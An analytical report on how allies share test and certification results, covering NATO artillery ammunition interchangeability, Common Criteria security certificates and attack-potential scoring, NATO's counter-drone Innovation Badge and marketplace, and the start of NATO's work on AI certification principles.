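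In a Reuters report relayed by Euromaidan Press' *Reuters* (2024), a NATO official called the alliance's standardisation "good on paper but not so good in the field". According to the report, NATO enforces standards for rifle ammunition, but its standard for artillery is voluntary and 14 countries have kept the option to diverge from it.

Admiral Rob Bauer, then chair of NATO's Military Committee, blamed commercial interests. Kyiv Independent's *NATO official* reports that he told Reuters a company whose shells fit only its own gun can force the gun's users to buy them. Militarnyi's *NATO urges common standards for artillery ammunition* reports that he also said falling defence budgets after the Cold War had led everybody to protect their own industry.

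Physical compatibility was probably the smaller part of the problem, since Johnson found that the shells fit and, according to the Reuters report relayed by Online.UA, they worked in all Western guns. But Bauer's point about industry holds for data and contracts. Tasman notes that companies often own the technical data and are reluctant to share them with competitors, and that gun contracts may guarantee the guns only with certain brands of ammunition.

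Speakers at a conference in May 2024 described Ukraine as the most interoperable country in Europe. According to *Future Artillery 2024* (Fiorenza, 2024), this was because Ukraine could use American shells, which European NATO members could not. The Americans sent Ukraine the firing tables along with the shells. A country at war also has less reason to wait for its own full certification, though Ukrainian crews bore the risk of using untested combinations of guns and ammunition.

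### NATO's production plan

Allied defence ministers endorsed an updated Defence Production Action Plan on February 13, 2025. Its passage on ammunition (NATO, 2025) commits the allies to very little. They "have been invited" to share data for the interchangeability tables and for cross-certification, write NATO standards into contracts with industry, and join multinational testing of artillery ammunition. The plan also invites them to endorse the NATO Ammunition Recognition Programme. Tasman describes the programme as an attempt to deal with national laws that require national certification, and with differences in what countries accept.

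The firmest promise is that NATO's Allied Command Transformation "will finalise" the establishment of a centre of excellence for indirect fire (artillery and similar weapons). Tasman reports that NATO is setting up such a centre in Slovakia, and links it to the need for more capacity to test large calibres. The centre could help resolve disagreements about measurements, but no centre could test 60,000 combinations. NATO also has software that can estimate some missing results from tests of similar combinations, so national certifiers would have to decide how far to trust the estimates.

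Tasman suggests that Ukraine arguably has the best information on which combinations work, and NATO's experts have been collecting it. That information could save a lot of testing, but a crew under fire is unlikely to have measured the pressure in the barrel or recorded the temperature of the charge. Ten thousand shots without an accident would be good evidence that a combination is usually safe. A certifier would still want to know how close those shots came to the gun's limits.

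## Security certificates for software under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of firewalls, smart cards and similar products. These products are harder to test than ammunition. A laboratory knows roughly what heat, pressure and age will do to ammunition, but security products have to withstand people who study them and look for a way in. Countries that have joined the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept one another's certificates, within limits. The CCRA is the closest older precedent for sharing test results on military AI, which will also face deliberate attack. NATO officials compare the alliance's new Innovation Badge for counter-drone systems to the CCRA.

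The arrangement is civil in form, but defence and intelligence agencies run much of it. Signatories of the *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (CCRA, 2000) included the signals intelligence agencies of Australia and Canada, the security division of Norway's defence command, and Finland's finance ministry. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the US scheme. Sweden's certification body is part of FMV, the country's defence procurement agency, and casts Sweden's vote when new countries apply to join.

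### From security target to certificate

Suppose a company wants to sell a firewall to several allied armies. It first writes a security target, which describes the firewall, the protections it is supposed to provide, the conditions in which customers will use it and how thorough the evaluation will be. The company can base this on a protection profile, a set of requirements for a whole type of product. If several governments want firewalls that meet the same profile, one evaluation may satisfy them all.

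The company then hires a licensed laboratory, which examines and tests the firewall and writes a report. A national certification body reviews the work and issues the certificate. *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025) describes this division of labour in the American scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). Testing and certification are separate, as they are for aircraft, but here the company chooses and pays the laboratory that tests its product.

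The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. A higher level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product has more protections. According to a guide by IPA, Japan's agency for promoting information technology, the laboratory studies only the external interfaces at EAL 1. It also receives the internal design from EAL 2 upwards and the source code from EAL 4 upwards.

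At every level, the laboratory searches public sources for weaknesses in the firewall and in similar products, which may well have the same ones. It studies the company's documents, lists the ways an attacker might get around each protection, and tries the promising ones on the firewall.

A weakness counts only if it defeats a protection claimed in the security target, under the conditions assumed there. According to IPA, a product with a flaw that lets someone put it out of action can still pass if the flaw does not compromise any of the claimed protections. A firewall that passed on the assumption that it would sit in a locked room may have a weakness that anyone standing beside it could exploit. An army that installs the firewall in a truck therefore has to reassess it, as Australia does when it uses a certified aircraft in a new role or environment.

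### Scoring an attack

A laboratory that looks hard enough at complicated software will usually find something wrong with it. The useful question is how capable an attacker would have to be to exploit the problem. The Common Criteria answer it with a score called the attack potential, which adds up points for five things the attacker needs. IPA's guide, which follows version 3.1 of the evaluation method, gives these values:

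| What the attacker needs | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Less than a day: 0; up to a week: 1; up to two weeks: 2; up to a month: 4 |
| General expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0; restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 |
| Access to the product without being noticed | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; made to order: 7 |

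Suppose an expert could break into the firewall within two weeks by modifying an attack tool from the internet. The time is worth 2 points, the expertise 6 and the modified tool 4. The attacker needs no secret information and has unrestricted access to the firewall, so these factors add no points and the total is 12.

A "Basic" attacker can carry out an attack that scores 0 to 9, but a score of 10 to 13 requires an "Enhanced-Basic" attacker. Products at EAL 1 to EAL 3 have to resist only Basic attackers, so the firewall passes at those levels even though the laboratory has found a working attack. It fails at EAL 4 because products at that level have to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers.

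If somebody publishes a version of the tool that works on this firewall as it is, a proficient person can use it in less than a day with standard equipment. The score then drops to 3, and the firewall fails at every level even though its code has not changed. IPA therefore tells evaluators to use current information and not to rely on their experience of similar products.

The score also depends on judgement. If a second laboratory judged that a proficient person could carry out the first attack, the total would be 9 instead of 12, and the firewall would fail at EAL 1 to EAL 3 as well. There may also be several routes to the same weakness, such as a slow one for a layman and a quick one for someone with many computers. The laboratory has to score them all, and the product fails if any of them is too easy. A laboratory that overlooks the easiest route will therefore give too favourable a verdict,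 even if it adds up the scores correctly.

The Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) has five levels of vulnerability analysis. The evaluator acts as a Basic attacker at the first two levels, and as an Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High attacker at the third, fourth and fifth. But the annex on how to characterise these attackers is guidance, and national schemes may decide which ways of searching for vulnerabilities are acceptable, which known weaknesses evaluators should consider and how to deal with cryptography.

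NATO can specify how many bullets a laboratory must fire at a munition, and how fast, but it is much harder to define what counts as an expert. Anyone who grades an adaptive attack on an AI system, in which the attacker adjusts to the system's defences, will have the same difficulty.

### The 2014 revision

Under the original arrangement, members recognised certificates up to EAL 4. In September 2012 the arrangement's management committee met in Paris and agreed to change this. Its statement, CCRA (2012), proposed that governments, companies and laboratories write "collaborative" protection profiles together. All the members agreed that this would help make results "repeatable, comparable, effective". Two objected to the other part of the plan, which limited recognition to EAL 2 for products evaluated without such a profile.

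The limit survived. The revised arrangement dates from September 8, 2014, and according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's information security authority, certificates issued under the old one before that date are still recognised. An article-by-article comparison by atsec (2014), a company that runs evaluation laboratories, quotes the new scope. Members now recognise two kinds of product certificate:

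- **With a collaborative protection profile:** the evaluation can include activities from levels up to EAL 4, if the profile calls for them.
- **Without one:** recognition stops at EAL 2.

Either kind can also cover flaw remediation, the developer's procedures for dealing with flaws that people report after the sale.

Suppose a German laboratory evaluates a database at EAL 4, including its source code, and no collaborative profile for databases exists. Canada would have recognised the whole result under the old rules, but under the new ones it only has to recognise as much as an EAL 2 evaluation would have covered. It may still use the rest of the German report as evidence.

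The official reason for the change was comparability. Gerald Krummeck, who headed atsec's German laboratory, was blunter in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012). As he understood it, the committee had failed to establish a common and sufficiently high standard for evaluations, and some countries had apparently concluded that they could not trust others' certificates at the higher levels. Slides from a smart card conference, CARDIS (2012), explain the change more mildly, citing a realisation that EAL 4 might not mean quite the same thing for a smart card as for a larger product. They call the change a "retreat to EAL2" for most product types.

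Krummeck's laboratory made its money from evaluations, and the new rules threatened to make its more thorough ones less valuable abroad. But his account fits what the members did. Despite a common standard, a common method and more than a decade of practice, they cut back recognition for the work that depends most on the evaluator's judgement and kept it where a detailed profile specifies what every laboratory has to do.

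One drawback of the change, atsec (2012) argued, was that governments were unlikely to get collaborative profiles for every type of product they needed evaluated. A company whose product had no profile might have to go through much the same evaluation in several countries, and its customers would probably pay for the repetition.

### Classified information and checks between members

Even within these limits, a member can refuse to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with national law. It can also refuse when it is considering the product for protecting classified information, but the refusal then applies only to that use. For example, a defence ministry could reject a foreign certificate for a firewall on its secret network while the same country's tax office accepts it.

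European Union governments are less willing to rely on one verdict for encryption products. A list of approved products from the Council of the EU (2015) names two evaluators for each of several devices. For example, the German authority evaluated an encryption box from the German company secunet, and then the Dutch authority evaluated it. The Dutch authority was also the second evaluator for a Swedish device. This deliberate duplication gives a second team the chance to catch what the first missed.

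For ordinary certificates, members check one another's certification bodies. Some countries accept certificates but don't issue them. A country that also wants to issue them must first let experts from other members follow its work on an actual evaluation, a process called shadow certification. Members then reassess each body about every five years.

These checks examine evaluation work more directly than the visits used for airworthiness recognition, but they still cover only a small sample. An assessor who follows one firewall evaluation closely will learn whether the certification body asks its laboratories good questions, but not whether every laboratory would recognise an easy attack on a different kind of product.

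### Smart cards and the European scheme

For a few types of product, European countries went further than the worldwide arrangement. Their agreement is known as SOG-IS, after the group of senior officials behind it. Its third version, SOG-IS (2010), defines "technical domains" in which members recognise certificates at higher levels. A certification body has to qualify for each domain separately. According to BSI, only the German, French, British and Dutch bodies had qualified for smart cards when the agreement took effect. The other members could rely on the work of these four bodies without assuming that every member was equally skilled at testing a chip's resistance to attack.

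Smart cards suit deep recognition because they are small and resemble one another, and because the people who make, attack and certify them have come to agree on what counts as a hard attack. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* records that agreement and scores each attack in two parts, the effort of finding it and the effort of repeating it. A bank needs to know both because the first person to break its card may need months and an expensive laboratory, but if that person publishes a script, the next attacker may need only an afternoon.

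The thresholds are different too. In the general method, an attack that scores 10 is already beyond a Basic attacker. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, lists the bands for smart cards:

| Score of the attack | The card resists attackers up to |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | High |

The points for each factor also differ, so nobody can compare a smart card's score directly with a firewall's. An ally who sees only "Moderate" on a certificate needs to know which table the laboratory used.

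The EU has since turned the agreement into law. According to the European Commission's regulation, the EU's own Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, builds on SOG-IS, including the group's procedures and documents. The scheme has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how strong an attacker the laboratory assumed. The scheme also adopted the smart card guide, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published an updated version, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*, in February 2025. Britain, one of the four countries that first qualified for smart cards, has left the EU and does not belong to the scheme.

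### How NATO uses the certificates

NATO buys a lot of commercial software and does not want to re-evaluate all of it. NATO's *Technical and Implementation Directive on Introducing Secure Systems and Solutions* (2021) calls for reusing as much existing evidence as possible, so that NATO can spend its money on essentials such as stronger cryptography. The directive strongly encourages the use of certified products but does not treat a certificate as sufficient by itself.

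Suppose NATO is setting up a new headquarters network and needs a firewall. The country responsible for the project works out the requirements and, together with the security accreditation authority, assesses the risks. A NATO country then has to confirm that the firewall's protections work as claimed. It can do this in three ways, which NATO treats as equivalent:

1. The firewall has a Common Criteria certificate against a protection profile that NATO has approved, and a NATO country endorses it.
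2. A NATO country certifies the firewall under the Common Criteria and adds a written explanation of how the evaluated requirements meet NATO's policy for firewalls.
3. A NATO country certifies or approves the firewall by some other method, and again explains how it meets NATO's policy.

In each case a particular ally must vouch for the product. The first route takes the least extra work, because somebody has already compared the profile with NATO's needs. One NATO country can approve a profile for the whole alliance by endorsing it, but it must supply evidence that the profile meets NATO's requirements, and the other members can ask to see that evidence. If they find a gap, they raise it first with the endorsing country and then, if necessary, with NATO's Consultation, Command and Control Board.

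NATO may also want a feature that the profile leaves out. The firewall then needs additional evaluation, probably outside the recognition arrangement. If NATO can release the requirement, it reports it to the group that writes the profile, hoping the next version will include it.

NATO is stricter than the CCRA about which country issued a certificate. Japan belongs to the CCRA, so Germany would recognise a Japanese certificate within the usual limits. NATO recommends certificates recognised under the CCRA and encourages those from its own members, but it accepts certificates from partner countries such as Japan only case by case, with the board's approval. When NATO relies on a protection profile, the certification must take place in a NATO country.

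A Common Criteria certificate does not replace NATO's separate requirements for cryptography and for equipment that leaks information through stray electronic signals. Cryptography for classified information follows its own directive, which has its own levels of strength, and some encryption products need approval from NATO's Military Committee.

Once NATO has a suitable firewall, the accreditation authority must still approve how the project team configures it. The team then tests the whole network and has it audited. NATO lists approved products in a catalogue, with a warning that choosing from the list "does not guarantee an overall secure system/network". For example, even an excellent firewall protects very little if someone connects a cable that bypasses it.

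The American approach is broadly similar. According to NSA (2023), products that complete the American evaluation go on a list from which the Defense Department and other operators of national security systems may buy. But national policy prefers solutions that layer two or more evaluated products, where these exist and meet the need. NSA's programme for protecting classified data with commercial products also relies on layering, together with proper configuration. An attacker who gets through one certified product then faces another, ideally with different flaws. The Americans are evidently willing to use certified products to protect secrets, but they plan for the possibility that a certificate is wrong.

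### When the product changes

A certificate applies to one version of a product, and companies update software often. Rolf counted more than 250 validated products, in more than 1,000 configurations, in the American scheme in March 2025.

When a company changes a certified product, it can send the certification body an analysis of how the change affects security. If the body considers the change minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate without a new round of test attacks. If it considers the change major, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again but can reuse the parts of the earlier work that still apply.

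If the maker of a firewall redesigns a menu, the certification body can probably treat the change as minor, but if the maker replaces the code that checks passwords, a laboratory needs to look at it. Certifiers can usually tell such cases apart because a programmer can say which parts of the code changed and what depends on them. Retraining an AI model can shift its behaviour in ways that nobody can determine by inspecting the changes to the model, so a certifier would find it much harder to call any retraining minor.

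Adding a new version to a certificate also doesn't involve checking the product against new attacks. The firewall whose easiest attack scored 12 would keep its certificate through repeated minor updates, even if a published tool had since lowered the score to 3. A company can ask a laboratory to reassess an unchanged product against current attacks. Certificates also normally expire after five years, which is a long time for a firewall.

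While waiting for certification leaves an army's software with a hole that attackers now know about, installing an urgent security fix immediately may mean running a version that no one has certified. Installing the fix right away is usually sensible, but the official who accredited the network has to be willing to accept the change.

NATO requires countries that sponsor products in its catalogue to update the entries at least once a year and state how long each certificate or approval is valid. When NATO approves a new version of an approved profile, new purchases have to follow it. Equipment already in service moves to the new version through the accreditation process.

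The standard also changes over time. Schemes stopped accepting most new evaluations under version 3.1 after June 2024, according to atsec (2024), and the last exceptions for older protection profiles run until the end of 2027. In May 2026, ISO published a new edition of the part that defines the assurance requirements (ISO, 2026). Two valid certificates for similar firewalls can therefore be based on different editions of the standard.

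### Paperwork, lenient laboratories and broken chips

The most common complaint about the Common Criteria is that laboratories spend too much time on documents and too little on attacks. Krummeck feared that collaborative profiles would make this worse. He thought the people writing them wanted to "program their evaluation robots" with instructions so specific that every laboratory would get the same result. He argued that products differ too much for this and that an evaluation is worthless if it only follows a checklist. He compared a good evaluator to a doctor, who may start with a form but must be able to diagnose a disease that is not on it. He could accept two evaluators reaching different verdicts as long as each explained the reasoning well enough for others to challenge it.

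One reader of Krummeck's article objected that laboratories can make tests repeatable without prescribing them in advance, by recording their work carefully enough for another laboratory to repeat it. Krummeck agreed. Another reader pointed out that the old evaluations took so long and cost so much that the certified product was sometimes no longer on sale. This reader also thought that the new approach did not change vulnerability analysis, and that some subjectivity was acceptable there.

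A certificate is useless if the product is no longer sold, however skilled the evaluator was. But when only a few tests are prescribed, a company can prepare for exactly those, and attackers have no reason to limit themselves to them. Eurosmart (2019), an association of the European smart card industry, similarly distinguished automated "push-button" testing from the expert attacks used in high-level evaluations. It did not oppose automated tests, but wanted buyers to understand their limits. Its members have a commercial interest in this distinction because they sell products that have undergone the more expensive expert testing.

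France and Germany have tried a different remedy. Both offer certificates based on a fixed amount of evaluation time, which limits the cost and leaves less room for paperwork. Their mutual recognition agreement, published by the French authority ANSSI, commits them to maintaining trust in each other's technical judgement through "open discussion and debate" as well as a common approach to the method, so they evidently do not expect the method to be enough by itself.

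A second criticism is that developers hire the laboratory that evaluates their product, an arrangement described on the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in 2001 that companies would shop around for the most lenient laboratory. Mutual recognition widens the choice, because a company can look for one in any country that issues certificates and then use the result everywhere else.

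To guard against lenient evaluations, the schemes require laboratories to be licensed, a government body to review every evaluation, and other governments to check that body. These checks should catch a laboratory that is careless in general. They are less likely to catch one that does everything required but stops looking for flaws a little early, because its file would look much the same as a more thorough laboratory's. Outsiders cannot easily measure how often this happens. A company may also choose a laboratory for innocent reasons, such as a shorter queue or experience with its type of product. The EAL 2 limit on recognition reduces the potential damage, because a company gains less abroad from a lenient evaluation at a higher level.

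Certified products that turned out to be broken are the hardest cases for defenders of the system. In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that widely used security chips from the German company Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys. Anyone with enough computing power could work out some of the secret keys from the public ones. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards. The chips had passed Common Criteria evaluations at high levels, in the product category where European laboratories have the most experience.

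The attack was new, and a laboratory can only score attacks that somebody has thought of. But the laboratories had far better access to the chips' design than the researchers, who discovered the weakness in how the chips chose their keys by studying the keys themselves. The Canadian authority advises buyers never to judge risk by a certificate alone, and to consider the vendor's reputation, reliability and country of origin. This advice would not have helped Estonia much, because it had bought certified chips from a reputable company in an allied country.

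## The NATO Innovation Badge for counter-drone systems

A counter-drone system can become obsolete within months, so an evaluation as slow as those behind many security certificates would often come too late. As a quicker alternative, NATO plans to test these systems on shared ranges and award an Innovation Badge, with scores that any ally can use. It has also opened a marketplace where allies can buy counter-drone systems without holding their own competitions.

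The badge comes from NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), which allied leaders endorsed on June 25, 2025. Under the plan, allies should generally take no more than 24 months from identifying a need to having a new product in their forces. Market research should take about three months, and testing and integration should take no more than 12 months once an ally has found possible products.

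To meet these targets, the allies agreed to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks", which would include paying for a product that proves disappointing. They did not agree to more danger for soldiers, but a shorter test programme may miss faults that a longer one would find.

The allies also pledged to speed up "cross-recognition of certification standards" on a voluntary basis. The plan lists no certificates that they must accept, so a country can endorse it and still repeat every test. A related scheme lets allies buy a product that another ally's innovation agency has chosen in a competition, without holding a second one. They may still need their own safety approval.

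### How the badge is supposed to work

After a NATO briefing in Riga in 2026, the news site UK Defence Journal described the badge as a quality assurance mark, not a certification. A formal certification would imply a fixed, binding standard, and the process would be too slow for drones. A senior official called the badge "an assurance level by a trusted party" and compared it to the Common Criteria.

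For the badge, NATO would score each system from one to ten for each use case, such as defending a single site, a border or a convoy, instead of setting a single pass mark. A system might score eight for guarding a command post but only three for protecting a convoy, perhaps because its radar works poorly on a moving truck. A country that only wants to guard command posts could ignore the convoy score.

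Six Innovation Ranges, in Latvia, Estonia, Finland, Sweden, Italy and the Netherlands, are supposed to do the testing. Latvia's range, at the Sēlija training area, is the most active. It planned five test campaigns for 2026, and 17 companies, four of them Ukrainian, took part in the first in March, according to UK Defence Journal. The ranges are mainly for newer companies, because large arms manufacturers can already use national test sites.

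NATO is adapting the test method from a European civil standard for counter-drone systems. It worked with Britain, the Netherlands and Latvia to decide which civil use cases suit military needs and which need additions. The official wanted a method flexible enough to change with the technology. This is sensible, but a seven from 2026 might not mean the same as a seven from 2028, so a buyer would need to know which version of the method the testers used.

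Observers from other ranges are supposed to attend each range's tests, so that Latvia and Italy apply the method in the same way. This is better than relying on presentations, as much airworthiness recognition does, because an observer at Sēlija can watch the test itself. The observer would probably notice if the Latvian team repeated a failed interception and recorded only the second attempt.

But observers cannot make conditions the same at every range. A camera that easily detects a drone in Italian sunshine may work less well in Latvian rain. The ranges also specialise in different things, so a company may not be able to choose the one whose terrain is most like its customer's.

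### What happens after an update

The badge applies to the exact configuration that was tested. According to one of the two reports, a significant change to the system reduces the badge's validity; according to the other, the company must have the system tested again. A minor update might not affect the badge, but NATO and its members were still negotiating what counts as minor and had not settled how often a company would need to return to a range.

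These questions matter a great deal for systems that recognise drones by comparing them with a library of known types. When a new drone appears, the company will want to add it to the library immediately. Even a tiny change could make the system mistake a harmless drone for the new one. If the system uses a trained model instead, adding the new drone may require retraining, which can change how the model responds to all the others.

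A strict rule would give companies a reason to put off useful updates. Sēlija's campaigns were two months apart in 2026, so a company that updated its software just after one campaign could be without a valid badge until the next. A lenient rule could let many small changes add up to a system that nobody has tested. NATO could let companies install urgent updates at once and require them to run a short set of standard tests before the next full campaign, but it has not announced such an arrangement.

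### Whether NATO has awarded a badge

NATO planned to finish the rules over the summer of 2026 and, after the September campaign, to award the first badges for a small number of systems and use cases. It is unclear whether this pilot took place or whether any system has a badge.

There are some signs of delay. In Ruitenberg's *NATO to cultivate vetted counter-drone vendor pool* (2026), Claudio Palestini, NATO's head of innovation and technology adoption, said NATO would sign contracts with suppliers by the summer, then test their systems against standard procedures, ideally in September. But the marketplace did not open until November, so the tests may have slipped too. NATO would also have had good reason to mention badges at the launch if the systems on sale had earned them, but The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026),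 which is based on NATO's announcement, does not mention any.

*Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) describes two weeks of NATO experiments that October at the Sēlija and Ādaži training areas in Latvia, including trials that combined several counter-drone systems in layers. Companies used the time to improve their products as well as test them. This is useful work, but it is poorly suited to awarding a badge, which has to apply to a fixed configuration.

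### The marketplace

NATO (2026) announced the marketplace on November 5. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys much of the alliance's technology, manages it. At launch it offered 16 solutions from five companies: Alta Ares, Axon Enterprise, Northrop Grumman, OSL UK and Quantum Systems. Cazalet (2026), in *Procurement in one day*, lists the four scenarios that they cover:

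- **Point protection:** a small site, such as a command post.
- **Area protection:** a site up to 3 km across, such as an airbase.
- **Border protection:** a 20 km stretch of border.
- **Convoy protection:** a convoy up to 300 metres long, moving at up to 50 km/h.

NCIA has signed framework contracts, which fix the terms in advance so countries can order without another tender. According to The Brussels Times, the contracts run for 18 months, and NATO intends to hold regular competitions to bring in newer technology.

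Eighteen months is a long time in counter-drone technology. Companies had to submit their bids by mid-May 2026. If the contracts started around the November launch, a country could place an order in spring 2028 based on figures from two years earlier.

### What testing stood behind the listing

The tender documents support a more modest claim than accounts of the launch, which suggest that NATO had already tested the systems. Cazalet describes the systems as "tested and verified", and according to Shephard's *Can NATO’s CUAS marketplace turn urgent demand into deliveries?*, NCIA evaluated them and countries can buy them without doing their own evaluation.

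The bidder's own government made the first check. NCIA's *Notification of Intent to Invite Bids* (2025) required that government to certify that the company had systems in operational use with allied forces or NATO bodies. Only systems that had completed field testing in representative conditions were eligible, which ruled out prototypes. But the form had no space for test results, so NCIA relied on the government's declaration without seeing the evidence, and that government may well have wanted its own company to win.

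Companies then bid in writing. NCIA's *Invitation For Bids* (2026) allowed up to 20 pages of technical material for each type of contract, plus a spreadsheet in which the company entered its own performance figures. It stated that a technical demonstration "will not be required".

NCIA planned two contracts for each of nine combinations of scenario and equipment, one for the best value and one for the cheapest acceptable system. In the best-value competition, technical quality counted for 90% of the score and price for 10%. In the other, NCIA started with the lowest price and checked whether the company's figures met the minimum requirements. They included the following:

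| Property | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Detecting a small quadcopter that gives off radio signals | At 2 km |
| Detecting a small attack drone that gives off none | At 1 km |
| Detecting a large attack drone like the Shahed | At 5 km |
| Probability of stopping a drone from reaching its target | 70% |
| Drones it can deal with at once | 3 |
| Cost of stopping each drone | No more than EUR 20,000 |
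| Tracks that do not correspond to a real object | No more than 70% |
| Risk of harm to people or property nearby | May be high |

Some of these minimums are very low. If three drones attacked at once and the system had a 70% chance of stopping each, independently of the others, it would stop all three only about a third of the time. A system could also qualify even if most of the objects on its screen were false detections. An army defending a trench might accept false detections and a high risk to bystanders, but an airport near a city could not.

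NCIA did ask for evidence from outside the companies. Each bidder had to describe three relevant contracts, and those customers were to send performance questionnaires directly to NCIA. Bidders also had to state how many similar systems were in service and for how long, leaving out trials and demonstrations. These checks should have exposed a company whose product had never worked, but they are much less likely to reveal that a claimed 80% success rate was really 60%, because a customer may never have measured the rate.

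Most likely, NCIA chose the systems from written bids, customer references and records of use, and companies and individual countries did most of the field testing behind them. NATO may have added tests before it signed the contracts, since it changed other terms after February, when the invitation still set the contract length at 12 months. But none of the accounts of the launch describes a common test that all 16 systems went through.

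All 16 systems have been deployed in allied countries and Ukraine. In one respect that is better evidence than a range test, because the Russians are trying to get past Ukraine's defences. But soldiers rarely have time to record how many drones a system missed, or whether jamming or bad weather brought down the drones credited to it. Evidence from Ukraine's use of artillery ammunition has the same weakness.

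### Money for more tests

NATO has set aside EUR 3.1 million for countries and NATO commands to test the selected systems further, according to The Brussels Times. Palestini said in May that countries could use common funding to try a system before deciding whether to buy it, for example by leasing it for a month or two.

The December 2025 notice gave the same amount as the estimated value of the first order under the contracts. If it is the same money, NATO planned this spending before any company had bid, so it cannot reflect doubts about the selected systems.

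The funding suggests NATO doesn't expect a listing to be enough for every buyer. A country may need to know whether the system works with its own radars and command software, or whether the jammer interferes with its radios. No shared test could establish this for all 32 members. But some buyers will probably also want to check the basic performance figures, since the companies supplied them.

Spread evenly, the money comes to about EUR 194,000 for each system. At the highest cost the tender allowed, ten interceptions would use up that amount, leaving nothing for the lease, the target drones or the range. Countries could get more from the fund by sharing their results. If Estonia tested a system and gave Finland the full record, Finland could spend its share on something Estonia had not tested. It is unclear whether NATO requires countries that use the fund to share results.

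### Hits and misses in Latvia

The published results from Sēlija come mostly from demonstrations. In Ruitenberg (2026), in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses*, several European companies sent interceptor drones after target drones on May 26, in front of military officers and officials:

- **Eraser:** the Latvian company's first attempt failed and the target returned unharmed, but a later one succeeded.
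- **Nordic Air Defence:** its Kreuger 100 hit the target, missed on the second attempt and hit again on the third.
- **Origin Robotics:** its Blaze, which uses computer vision to follow a drone while a person decides whether to set off the warhead, hit its target.

These results come from too few attempts to be used as scores. Two hits out of three are statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. To be 95% confident that an interceptor succeeds more than 70% of the time, the minimum in NCIA's tender, testers would need nine hits in a row, or more attempts if any missed. They would need to repeat this for each type of target, and probably again at night and in bad weather. A badge with separate scores for several scenarios could therefore require dozens of interceptions.

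The cleared ground at Sēlija is also too small for some scenarios. It is about 2 km square, but the border scenario is 20 km long and the area scenario can be 3 km across. A convoy at 50 km/h would cross the clearing in less than two and a half minutes. Unless the testers can use much more land and airspace, they will have to test parts of a scenario and estimate the rest. Buyers should be able to see which parts of a score come from estimates.

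Testers also have to agree on what counts as stopping a drone. At the October experiments, Cazalet photographed a Shahed-like target still in a long glide after an interceptor hit it. Under NCIA's tender, a drone counts as stopped if it cannot reach the protected area, so the same hit could be a success 10 km from an airbase and a failure 1 km away. As with munitions, a country that has the film and the flight path can judge for itself, but one that has only the score has to accept the testers' decision.

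### Buyers with different thresholds

The scores could deal with differences in risk tolerance fairly well. Suppose a system scores six for point protection. Latvia, which needs defences quickly after repeated drone incursions, might buy it to guard a fuel depot, while Germany might insist on an eight for an airbase full of expensive aircraft. Neither country would have to repeat the test or persuade the other to change its standard. If the test gave only a pass or fail, they would first have to agree on the minimum performance needed to pass.

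But whoever decides how much each property counts towards a single score makes part of the buyer's decision about risk. A system that stops nearly every drone but endangers people nearby might score six, and so might a safe one that lets more drones through. Latvia and Germany could weigh those risks themselves if NATO published the main measurements alongside the score, or at least gave them to allied governments.

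A buyer could also combine systems. Two systems that each stop 70% of drones would together stop 91% if they fail independently. But if both depend on the same kind of radar, a drone that one misses will probably get past the other too, and their separate scores would not show this.

### Opponents who adapt after the test

The scores are much less informative when the enemy changes tactics. NATO ties the badge to the configuration of the defensive system, but the enemy can change the configuration of its drones. A system that jams radio links might earn a nine against radio-controlled drones. If the enemy then guides its drones through fibre-optic cables, there is no radio link to jam. The badge would still be valid because the company hasn't changed its system, but the score of nine would be badly misleading.

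Major Modris Kairišs, whose centre runs the Latvian range, told Ruitenberg that drones were "a couple of steps ahead" of the defences against them. He added that the defence has to succeed every time because an attacker needs only one drone to get through.

NATO could reduce the problem by dating every score, listing the drones used in the tests and requiring new tests when the threat changes. These steps would not measure how well a system copes with a drone its makers have never seen. Testers would need a team to study the system, modify its own test drones and attack again to measure that.

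Such a team would make the scores harder to compare. Even with observers from every other range watching, a clever team in Finland might defeat a system that a less experienced team in Italy would have rated highly. A fixed set of targets avoids this problem but, like a fixed list of security tests, lets companies prepare for the test. NATO could report the two kinds of test separately. The first report would give a score against standard drones, which allies could compare, and the second would describe what the attacking team tried, how long it took and what worked. The second would be more useful to an ally, but NATO would have to keep it out of companies' catalogues because it would be just as useful to an enemy.

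## NATO's AI certification standard and other proposals for shared AI assurance

The Innovation Badge covers only counter-drone systems. More than two years before announcing the badge, NATO began work on a certification standard for all kinds of military AI. It planned to finish the standard by the end of 2023, but there is no public sign that it has.

The European Defence Agency, the AUKUS countries, think tanks and industry groups have also proposed ways to share the work of checking AI. Most of these proposals would help allies describe and test AI in similar ways. A few would have one country accept another's assessment, but the most developed of those covers how well a computer system protects secrets rather than how an AI model behaves.

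### Six principles and an "and/or"

The standard grew out of NATO's first AI strategy, which defence ministers endorsed in October 2021. The allies committed to six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that does something its users did not intend.

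NATO's reliability principle is the one closest to robustness. It requires every AI application to have well-defined uses, and the application's safety, security and robustness are subject to testing within those uses for as long as it is in service. Testing can include "established NATO and/or national certification procedures". The explainability principle similarly allows verification at "either a NATO and/or national level".

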